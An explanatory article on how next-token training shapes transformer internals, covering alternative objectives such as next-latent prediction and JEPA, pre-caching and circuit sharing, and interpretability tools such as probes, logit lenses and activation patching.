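A transformer is scored on its outputs, but training also makes detailed corrections to its middle layers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates, calculates how a small change to each weight in each layer would affect the loss. All of these corrections depend on how the weights affect the scored tokens, whereas in predictive coding a brain area can have its own error to reduce. Evolution produced that arrangement over many generations, and next-token training is not guaranteed to produce an equivalent inside a network.

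The evidence is mixed on whether models learn the kind of world model that Alexander expects. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on 91 million random routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The model with ordinary next-token training always ranked a legal turn first on routes like those it had seen. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it gave the same continuation only 65% of the time. A model with an accurate street map would always do so. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the model's answers contained streets that do not exist.

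This specialised model predicted almost perfectly from a confused picture of the city, though a large model trained on varied text might form a clearer one. Alexander expects people and models to have different strengths and weaknesses depending on their prediction tasks. He objects only to describing the difference as one between real thought and mere prediction.

### Scoring several tokens at once

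If the training objective limits what a model represents, developers can change it. Multi-token prediction asks the final vector h_t at each position for the next n tokens instead of one:

L = −Σ_t Σ_{i=1}^{n} log p_i(x_{t+i} | h_t).

The additional predictions often come from extra output components that developers can remove after training. To support these predictions, the vector at each position has to carry information about later tokens, even if the next token doesn't depend on that information. Some of the model's processing therefore does something other than help produce the next token, although training still scores only tokens.

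Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared models trained with the two objectives. They compressed the models' internal vectors into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes from before an answer revealed about codes later in the answer. Multi-token training made the models' internal states modestly less limited to information about nearby tokens. The states also varied with the task, holding information about distant tokens when the task required it and mostly about nearby ones when it didn't.

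### Scoring the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues went further and gave the network an internal vector to predict. In their method, next-latent prediction, a small extra network takes the final vector at one position and the token that comes next, and predicts the final vector at the following position:

ĥ_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}).

Training adds two penalties to the ordinary next-token loss. One measures the distance between the predicted vector ĥ_{t+1} and the actual h_{t+1}, and the other measures the difference between the token probabilities computed from those two vectors. Both penalties treat h_{t+1} as fixed, which helps prevent the network from making its vectors easier to predict by making them uninformative. After training, developers can discard the extra network and run the transformer as usual.

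The aim is to make h_t a belief state, meaning a summary of the text so far that is as useful for predicting the rest as the text itself. If both kinds of prediction were perfect, one could use h_t alone to get the correct probabilities for the next token, choose a token, compute h_{t+1}, and repeat to the end. So h_t would have to contain everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. Ordinary training does not require this, because a transformer can store a fact at an earlier position and use attention to look it up later.

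Teoh and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50 it can reach 24 by multiplying 90 by 8, subtracting 20 from 50, and dividing 720 by 30. A bad first step may look harmless until no way to the target is left. The model also had eight tokens without content before its answer, which gave it extra positions to compute in. With ordinary training it solved 33.1% of the puzzles. The other methods did better:

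| Training method | One step ahead | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

Most of the models' arithmetic errors came in the last equation, where a model that had not planned well could reach the target only by writing a false sum. Predicting hidden states helped most when models were trained to predict just one step ahead. With eight steps, multi-token prediction did almost as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from training models to predict further ahead, whichever method is used.

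The benefit nearly disappeared on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on eight sets of questions. Average accuracy was 58.82% with next-token training, 58.79% with next-latent prediction one step ahead, and 59.21% with next-latent prediction two steps ahead. The models with the extra objective were slightly worse at predicting the next token in held-out web text. Planning may help much more in Countdown than in most text, or a difference may appear only in larger models.

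Even so, the vectors carried information about later text. Starting from one final vector, and without using the text again, the small network could draft several tokens for the full model to check. On Wikipedia articles, the full model accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens beyond the next one, although training had extended only two steps ahead.

Brasoveanu and colleagues tried next-latent prediction on small datasets of 10 million and 100 million words. They compare this objective to a limit on human listeners, who have to compress speech as they hear it because it fades from memory so fast. Transformers don't have this limit. In the 10-million-word experiments, the objective made the models' predictions fit human reading measurements better and raised scores on five of seven language tasks after fine-tuning. Changing the attention mechanism had a larger effect on grammar than the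 objective did.

Brasoveanu and colleagues also point out that the hidden-state loss applies while the model is processing context. In dialogue training, such a loss could therefore provide a training target for the user's words even when the token loss skips them. That target would still depend on output, because the model would be predicting a vector that the network uses to predict tokens.

### Predicting meaning instead of words

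The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued for predicting representations instead of raw data. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way to learn models of the world. According to *ER-JEPA* (2026), JEPA predicts abstract states without reconstructing every detail of the input. One network encodes the visible part of an image, and another encodes the whole image. A predictor then predicts the second network's vectors for the hidden parts. It does not have to get each leaf on a tree right if the vectors leave out such details.

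Researchers have had success with JEPA on images, video and audio. Text is harder, as Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, explain. When several answers are possible and the loss is the squared distance from the right one, the best prediction is their average:

g*(context) = Σ_s p(s | context) h(s),

where s is a possible completion and h(s) is its vector. "She took the ___ to work" could continue with "bus", "dog" or "blame", and the average of their vectors may represent nothing that fits. A next-token model avoids this problem because it can give each word its own probability. A JEPA model can reduce its loss by making the vectors for different words more alike, which destroys the information it was supposed to learn.

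Dinh and Vo trained a simple form of JEPA, a model that learns by predicting representations instead of tokens, on three million English sentences. They then tested whether its vectors could separate positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 50.02%, about the same as guessing. BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, reached 81.91% after training on the same number of sentences. The experiment tested only one form of JEPA at a small scale, and Dinh and Vo do not claim that predicting representations can never work for language.

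Keeping the next-token loss avoids the collapse. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, used pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a description in English and the matching computer code:

L = L_next-token + λ · d(Pred(Enc(description)), Enc(code)).

Enc gives the vector for a text, Pred predicts one vector from the other, d measures the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and λ sets how much that distance counts. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are formulas for finding patterns in text. Accuracy was 51.95% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.10% with the added term. The next-token loss was about the same in both cases, and ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce the distance between the paired vectors. So two models can predict tokens about equally well during training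 but differ in how they represent meaning and how well they do the task.

Most text does not come in such pairs. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, therefore tried a loss that needs only one text. It takes the final vectors at three positions s, r and t, in that order, and penalises bends in the path between them:

L_STP = 1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s).

The penalty is zero when the step from s to r points in the same direction as the step from r to t. On the same regular-expression task, a model trained with this penalty matched ordinary fine-tuning with a sixteenth of the examples. Huang and colleagues say this violates the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of training data. One narrow fine-tuning task is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The method also still needs the next-token loss to teach the model what to write.

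## Why does next-token training produce features the next token does not need?

A network trained to predict the next token can compute features at one position that do not help with the prediction there, even though the loss at each position depends only on that prediction. The small networks that computed the sine of a number their current output did not use did so because errors at later positions had shaped what they computed.

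### How later errors change earlier computation

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the network has to predict "to" at "keys", and it hardly matters for that prediction that the noun is plural. The plural matters at "cabinet", where the network has to predict "are", because a singular subject would call for "is". If attention carries information from the vector at "keys" to the position of "cabinet", the loss at "cabinet" depends on what the earlier vector contains. Backpropagation then sends the error at "cabinet" back through attention to the layers that ran at "keys", and training adjusts the weights so that the vector at "keys" records the plural more clearly.

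The whole update is a sum over pairs of positions. Let θ_i stand for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j. The weights are the same numbers everywhere, so the gradient of the total loss L adds up the contributions from each position that uses them:

∇_θ L = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at a position to improve that position's own prediction, and the terms with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. There are no terms with j < i, because a position cannot affect earlier ones. For a text with four predictions, six of the sum's ten terms concern later predictions. For a text with 1,000 predictions, 499,500 of the 500,500 terms do.

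However, many of these terms can be tiny. Wu and colleagues compared the two parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, a public model. The part from each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the part from all later predictions combined.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) pointed out informally that gradients flow through attention, so training shapes earlier computation partly to help predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues later formalized the idea and introduced a way to measure the effect.

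### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A vector can be useful later even if training did not shape it for that purpose. For example, recognising that a text is in French helps a model predict both the next word and the words after it, so later positions can reuse work the network would have done anyway. Wu and colleagues call such reusable information breadcrumbs. They use the term pre-caching when the network computes something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction.

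To separate the two, they trained models without the terms in which j > i, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model still uses attention, and a later position can learn to make better use of what it finds in earlier vectors. But an error at that later position cannot change the computation that produced those vectors. Formally, weights θ̃ are myopic if no other weights would do better at the present position while all earlier positions keep using θ̃:

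θ̃ ∈ argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best unrestricted model. A small gap means that breadcrumbs are enough for the task, while a large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching.

The sine task was designed to have a large gap. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a marker z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

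y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10 x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) x_n.

A two-layer network can do this efficiently if its first layer computes sin(10x_n) at every position, because attention in the second layer then only has to add up ten of those values. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute a function of all ten raw numbers in a single step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model at four values of p. They divided the loss by p so that the results would be easier to compare:

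| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss is less than 1/300 of the myopic model's. With p = 1, the myopic model does no better than a model that always answers zero, which has a loss of 1.26.

The factor of 10 inside the sine also makes the evidence from inside the network more reliable. It makes the sine oscillate so fast that its correlation with x_n is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear readout cannot produce the sine from the raw number. Wu and colleagues recovered the sine from the vector after the first layer, so the network must have computed it.

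### How much pre-caching ordinary text calls for

The sine task shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache. It does not show how often they do so in ordinary text, where much of what helps with the next word also helps later. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Next-token loss |
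|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did, on geometric average. Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without being trained to prepare for later tokens. At this scale, most of the benefit of earlier positions seems to come from breadcrumbs.

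The gap also depended on position in the text. On passages from books, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the very start, when there was little earlier text to use and it could devote all its computation to the next token. It soon fell behind as the text grew longer.

Arithmetic required more preparation. Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. With the lengths reversed, the scores were 51% and 41%. Both models were essentially perfect on easy products, such as those of two three-digit numbers.

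Larger models seem to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues used both ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap in loss grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. Their dataset was too small to train the large models from scratch, so they started from models already trained in the ordinary way. The result does not show how much worse a large model would perform if its training were myopic throughout. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little later text to prepare for, so models trained on long documents may benefit more from pre-caching.

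How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models producing strings from an artificial grammar prepared for only the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the models' internal states before the answer stayed informative about later steps, sometimes more than about the first step.

### Does preparing for later tokens cost anything now?

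Pre-caching may take up capacity that the network could otherwise use to predict the next token. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggested that a model with limited capacity might benefit from losing a little accuracy on one token to gain more on a later one.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens next-token prediction in the GPT-2 design. They trained a second network that took its information about earlier positions from an ordinary model that was already trained. Because the ordinary model had done the preparation, the second network could use all its computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation made the ordinary model's predictions only slightly worse.

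In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to separate predicting the next token from storing information for later predictions. They inserted an extra position after every token, so that the network reads the token at the first position and predicts the next token at the second. Later positions can always read the first position, but they can read the second only for the next 64 tokens. Training therefore shapes the first position mostly to help with later predictions and the second mostly to predict the next token.

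Monea and colleagues tried the new design at five model sizes, and it had a lower loss at all of them. The improvement was 0.042 for a model with 53 million parameters and 0.068 for one with 1.7 billion. Some of that improvement might come from the extra computation, so they also trained a control with the same extra positions. In the control, the same position made the prediction and stayed available to later text, as in the original design.

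Against this control, the advantage was between 0.019 and 0.021 at every size. Separating the jobs seems to help slightly, and the benefit of separation alone did not grow with model size in this range. Most comparisons used a single training run, though three repetitions at one of the smaller sizes gave the same ranking. The results support the suspicion, raised by the experiments with sleeping models, that predicting now and preparing for later interfere with each other. But the interference appears to be mild, which helps explain how an ordinary transformer can do both.

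### Same next token, different futures

For some artificial data, we can work out exactly what a predictor has to remember for later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied data from sources with hidden states. One example source repeats a three-token cycle of 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the source's position in the cycle from the tokens.

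Suppose the first two tokens are 0 and 1. The 0 cannot have been the random bit, because the fixed 0 would have followed it. So the observer has just seen the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, and the next token is the random bit.

Now suppose the first two tokens are 1 and 0. The 1 alone is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. The 0 cancels that difference, because the random bit that follows the fixed 1 is 0 only half the time, while the token that follows the random bit is always 0. The next token is therefore equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

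| Tokens seen | What comes next in the cycle | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random bit | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |

A model that kept only its prediction for the next token would treat these two histories alike, but it would need to distinguish them to predict the token after that.

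The observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a belief state, which Shai and colleagues write as a row of numbers η. After each token x, the best possible observer updates it by the rule

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Each entry of the matrix T^(x) gives the probability that the source, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the results, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

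To see whether networks keep such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers only to predict the next token. One data source repeatedly produced two random bits and then a third bit that was 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer of this source can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's vectors to the correct beliefs. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between states in the network's representation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network was therefore separating histories whose next-token predictions did not yet differ.

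In a control on another source, Shai and colleagues shuffled the pairing between texts and belief states, and the structure disappeared. This suggests that the belief states could not be recovered from just any set of vectors, even with a map fitted to them. The structure also emerged gradually during training, so it was not just a product of the network's design.

With the source that combined two random bits, no single layer represented the belief states well, and Shai and colleagues recovered them only by using the vectors from all the layers together. Much of the information was missing from the last layer, where the network can discard distinctions that do not affect the next token. With a source whose belief states usually gave different next-token predictions, the last layer kept them.

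The theory behind these experiments applies most directly to recurrent networks, which can predict as well as possible only if their single summary of the past includes everything relevant to the future. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that it also applies to transformers, which can look back through attention. Their experiments used sources with only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens, and did not test whether the networks used the beliefs they represented. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the random-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A full set of belief states for natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so a model could keep only a compressed version.

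### Features that spread through shared weights

A network can also compute a feature at a position where it helps with neither the current prediction nor any later one. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because it is useful at some positions, it may compute it at others as well. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing.

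They count a feature as useless for the next token if the best possible prediction of that token can do without it. To find out how such features arise, they choose a vector at one position i and one layer k, and divide the gradient into three parts. The method relies on a stop-gradient, which makes backpropagation treat the chosen vector as a constant. Comparing the gradient with and without the stop shows how much of it passed through that vector. With "sg" marking a loss computed with the stop in place, the parts are:

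- direct: ∇ℓ_i − ∇ℓ_i^sg,
- pre-cached: Σ_{j>i} (∇ℓ_j − ∇ℓ_j^sg),
- shared: Σ_j ∇ℓ_j^sg.

The direct part comes from the prediction at position i, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the vector. The shared part is the rest of the gradient, which does not pass through the vector but can still change it by changing the weights that produce it. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

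If training teaches the network to pre-cache something at position 10, and the same weights then compute it at position 20, the change counts as shared for position 20. A large shared part therefore shows that the network learned a feature through its use elsewhere, but not whether that use was for an immediate prediction or a later one.

Rofin and colleagues then measured how much each part contributed to a particular feature. They first trained a model to the end and found the direction w in its residual stream that stood for the feature. They trained the model again from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far the feature's value was from its value in the finished model:

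R = ½ (w·r_θ − w·r_θ*)²,

where r_θ is the current vector and r_θ* is the finished model's vector for the same text. The influence of one part of the gradient, G, is the rate at which R changes as the weights move along G:

I = d/dε R(θ + εG), at ε = 0.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the gradient brought the feature closer to its final form. Summing each part's influence over all training steps gives its total contribution.

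The reasoning was tested on two simple tasks. In the first, called Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and each of the next ten is the most common token from the first half, or one of the most common if there is a tie. Keeping a running record of the most common token doesn't help predict the random first half, but it becomes useful as soon as the second half begins. In the second task, Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed an "A" in the first half. The network can solve this by first marking each token that follows an "A" and then counting the marked tokens, which takes two layers of attention.

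Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to remove pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. When they removed both, the features were hardest to recover in the first half, where they had no immediate use. Restoring either pre-caching or circuit sharing made the features easier to recover.

Ordinary models and models with separate weights both solved Conditioned Majority almost perfectly, while myopic models got the first answer token right only 76% of the time. Circuit sharing can copy a useful feature to other positions, but myopic training doesn't reward marking the tokens after "A", because the mark doesn't help predict the next token at any position.

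### The squares that do not affect the next move

Othello is a harder test. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and capture a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Captured pieces change colour, and a move is legal only if it captures something. Researchers have trained transformers, known as OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from random games, with no board in the training data. Earlier studies recovered the colour of the piece on each square from the network's vectors, but later work found this internal board unreliable, especially when two different boards allowed the same moves.

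These boards share a next-token prediction but have different futures, much like the two histories in the three-token cycle. A piece's colour may not affect which moves are legal now but may determine whether a move is legal a few turns later.

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal moves. They then calculated how much each part of the gradient had contributed to representing the two kinds of square. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

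| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The network still learns to represent these squares because the pre-cached and shared contributions are both positive. But with no clear direct contribution, their combined contribution is lower than that for squares that do affect the next move, and the intervals for the two combined contributions do not overlap. This explains why the model represents these squares worse than the others. The difference in quality was present at every layer and grew toward the top, where the network's vectors are closer to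 its choice of move.

Circuit sharing seems to matter more here than pre-caching. The midpoint of its interval for the useless squares is about 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching, though the two intervals overlap slightly. The same weights have to track the board at every move, and a square that is irrelevant on one turn is often relevant on another. A network could compute less by identifying which squares matter and ignoring the rest, but training puts little pressure on it to learn this extra step.

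The figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Results for individual squares were noisy and changed during the game. But a separate comparison supports the role of pre-caching. A myopic version of the model learned less stably, never matched the ordinary model's performance, and represented the board much worse.

Training rewards preparation for later output, which explains some of what a model represents beyond its next token. Circuit sharing leaves other features in places where they may serve no purpose. Both kinds of feature are tied to output by training but not in function. Finding a feature that the next token does not need therefore doesn't show that the feature is there for later use. Nor does a large contribution from circuit sharing prove that a feature is idle, since that contribution describes how the network learned the feature,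 which may still be used at a later position.

### From grammar to computer code

Rofin and colleagues next trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, even though the TinyStories models were much smaller.

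The two gaps are not directly comparable because the studies used different texts, lengths of training and versions of myopic training. In Wu and colleagues' version, later errors could still adjust the weights that turn an earlier vector into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked those adjustments too, which may have widened the gap by making it harder for their myopic models to use breadcrumbs.

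Pre-caching made little difference to grammatical features. Rofin and colleagues recovered a word's part of speech and grammatical role about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. The direct part of the gradient also contributed significantly more to these features than the pre-cached part. This makes sense because knowing that the current word is an adjective helps predict the next one.

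The exception was a feature that recorded how far into the original story a passage came. Each training passage was 64 tokens from a random point in a story, so the model had to infer the passage's position from its content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct part did. Pre-caching began to contribute partway through training, perhaps because the network had by then developed a mechanism that used the feature.

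The full method requires training a model twice, which is too expensive for a large one. For Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute that needs only the finished model. They took thousands of features that another method had already extracted from one middle layer. For each, they removed the feature at one position i and measured the change d_j in the model's probabilities for the token at each later position j. They then divided the later changes by the immediate one:

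Q = Σ_{j>i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}.

A feature with Q = 1 affects the next token as much as all later tokens combined, and a higher Q means a larger share of its effect is on later tokens. This ratio approximates the balance between pre-cached and direct influence near the end of training, but we cannot infer from it how the feature first arose.

One of the lowest values was 0.011, for a feature that responds to the word "An". The highest, more than 13,000, was for a feature that responds to class and method definitions in computer code. A value that high also means that removing the feature hardly changed the next token. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were unusually common at both extremes. Code may require both kinds of feature because it has strict local rules and structures that open on one line and close many lines later. Rofin and colleagues used other language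 models to describe and classify the features, so some of the labels may be wrong. But when they strengthened features with high Q, Gemma wrote more code and more punctuation, which supports the link between high Q and code or text structure.

Rofin and colleagues found that features with high Q contributed less to predicting Gemma's upcoming tokens than features that mainly affected the next token. They trained simple readouts to predict up to five tokens ahead from one vector, then checked which features the readouts used. Earlier researchers had found that such readouts could often predict tokens several places ahead, and Wu and colleagues had offered pre-caching as one possible reason, so one might have expected features with high Q to reveal which words were coming.

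Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the ability to predict several tokens ahead comes from breadcrumbs. It is weaker evidence against preparation in general, because a feature can prepare for later text without identifying any word in it. For example, a feature recording that the text is inside a class definition can affect many later predictions, but each prediction also depends on the code in between. A readout trained to predict upcoming words could easily miss that kind of preparation.

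## How can researchers find information a model holds but does not say?

The simple readouts that Rofin and colleagues trained on Gemma's vectors were probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the text from one of a model's internal vectors. Probes are easy to train and take little compute, but a good score from one is easy to misread.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a noun is plural. The work has four steps:

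1. Collect a few thousand sentences and label one noun in each as singular or plural.
2. Run the model over the sentences without changing its weights, and save the vector h that one layer produces at each noun.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from most of the saved vectors.
4. Test it on the vectors it has not seen.

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W has one row for each label. The probe multiplies each row by h, adds an offset from b, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, using a loss like the next-token loss but with labels in place of tokens. With two labels, this amounts to finding a single direction that separates the model's vectors for singular and plural nouns. Repeating the procedure at other layers and positions shows where the property is easiest to read.

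Researchers usually use linear probes because a more powerful probe could learn to compute the answer itself. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher assigns each word a random label, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word.

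In an invented example with two equally common labels, a probe gets 92% of the real labels right and 71% of the random ones. Guessing would get about 50%, so this probe can memorise a fair amount. The difference between its two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 21 points. A larger probe might score 95% on the real labels and 91% on the random ones. Its accuracy is higher, but its selectivity is only 4 points, so its success is much weaker evidence about the model.

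### Present but not necessarily used

A selective probe shows that a vector contains some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it, because the probe's training does not depend on what the later layers do. The features that spread through shared weights are one reason to expect some information to go unused.

Even if a probe can predict later words from a vector, the model may not have planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task needs no planning. Or suppose a line of verse ends in "fright" and a probe on the next vector predicts that the following line will end in "night". The vector may hold only a copy of "fright", in which case the probe has learned to rhyme and the model may not yet have started computing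 a rhyme.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or spread over several layers, as the belief states were in Shai and colleagues' random-bit experiment.

Researchers find out whether a model uses an internal representation by changing the representation and watching the output. They can remove a feature (ablation), add a vector that stands for some property (steering), or replace a vector with the one the model produced while processing a different text (activation patching). All three are causal interventions, and the studies of rhyme below depend on them.

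### Reading a layer through the vocabulary

Another way to read a vector needs no labels. A model needs the unembedding matrix W_U only for the final vector, but a researcher can apply it to an earlier one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* (2020). At layer ℓ it computes

softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the rescaling step that the model normally applies just before the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, plausible guesses at the next token appeared in the middle layers and then became sharper.

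The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same way as the last layer. In some models they don't, and the lens lists nonsense. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore trained a small correction for each layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

They chose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the result match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

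Both lenses are biased towards output. They turn every vector into a prediction of the next token, so a feature indicating that the text is inside a class definition might appear as a few likely tokens or not at all. The tuned lens is more biased because it is trained to recover the final prediction and not to preserve anything else. A lens also cannot show an idea that no single token expresses. The model may therefore still represent a concept that is missing from the list. The Jacobian lens, which produced the word lists in the counting experiment, partly avoids the problem by including words the model might say later, but its results are still limited to words.

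### Moving a vector into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) describes a family of methods that use the model itself to put a vector into words. A researcher saves a vector from the model's run on one text, then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces a vector in that run with the saved one. The second prompt might give short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, followed by a placeholder. If the saved vector represents Liverpool and replaces the placeholder's vector, the model might continue with "a city in England".

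Transplanting a vector can produce a whole phrase as the answer, which no vocabulary lens can give. But the model's remaining layers keep processing after the transplant, and they may add that Liverpool is on the River Mersey even if the model never retrieved that fact while processing the original text. The model also tends to write fluent text whatever vector it receives, so researchers need to compare the result with what it writes after an unrelated transplant.

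Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, had already used transplants to ask how much one vector reveals about the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", it continues with "New York City". They took the vector at "in" and put it at the end of an unrelated prompt, such as a request to be told more about something, to see whether "York" and "City" would still follow. They also trained an artificial prompt, made of vectors instead of words, to bring out as much as possible, and fitted two kinds of linear map. The table gives each method's best accuracy at predicting what GPT-J itself would write:

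| Method | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Transplant into an ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to a later vector | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

The ordinary prompt probably did better further ahead because the transplanted runs also received the tokens in between, and "City" is much easier to predict after "New York". The linear maps received only the vector, and their accuracy fell by about half. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

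The trained prompt still did more than twice as well as a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it, so GPT-J's vectors carried some information about later tokens. Much of that information may come from phrases like "New York", where working out the next word also determines the one after.

### Directions the output barely reads

Some of what a model stores is almost invisible to the logit lens for a mathematical reason. The unembedding matrix can be written as a sum,

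W_U = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

where the v_k are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the u_k are patterns of token scores, and σ_k says how strongly the matrix reads each direction. Adding an amount c of v_k to the vector that enters the matrix changes the scores by cσ_k u_k. If σ_k is close to zero, the scores hardly move, however large c is.

Researchers have identified two things that models do with these directions. Both are more mundane than holding thoughts unrelated to the present token, though the directions look ideal for that.

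An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token of the text, which is then called an attention sink. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the signals responsible for this lie among the directions that least affect the output of the unembedding matrix. Suppressing a large share of the other directions did limited damage to the models' predictions as long as the attention sinks were preserved.

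The second use concerns confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) studies neurons that write almost entirely into directions the unembedding matrix ignores. The final rescaling step divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so a large component in an ignored direction shrinks everything else, including the part that determines the scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and no others matter, the model gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the model less confident, with probabilities of 73% and 27%.

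Content that the readout does not detect may still help predict the next token, since these neurons adjust that prediction. The attention sinks instead control what moves between positions. Neither is a hidden train of thought, though a model could also use the same directions to store content that nobody has yet identified.

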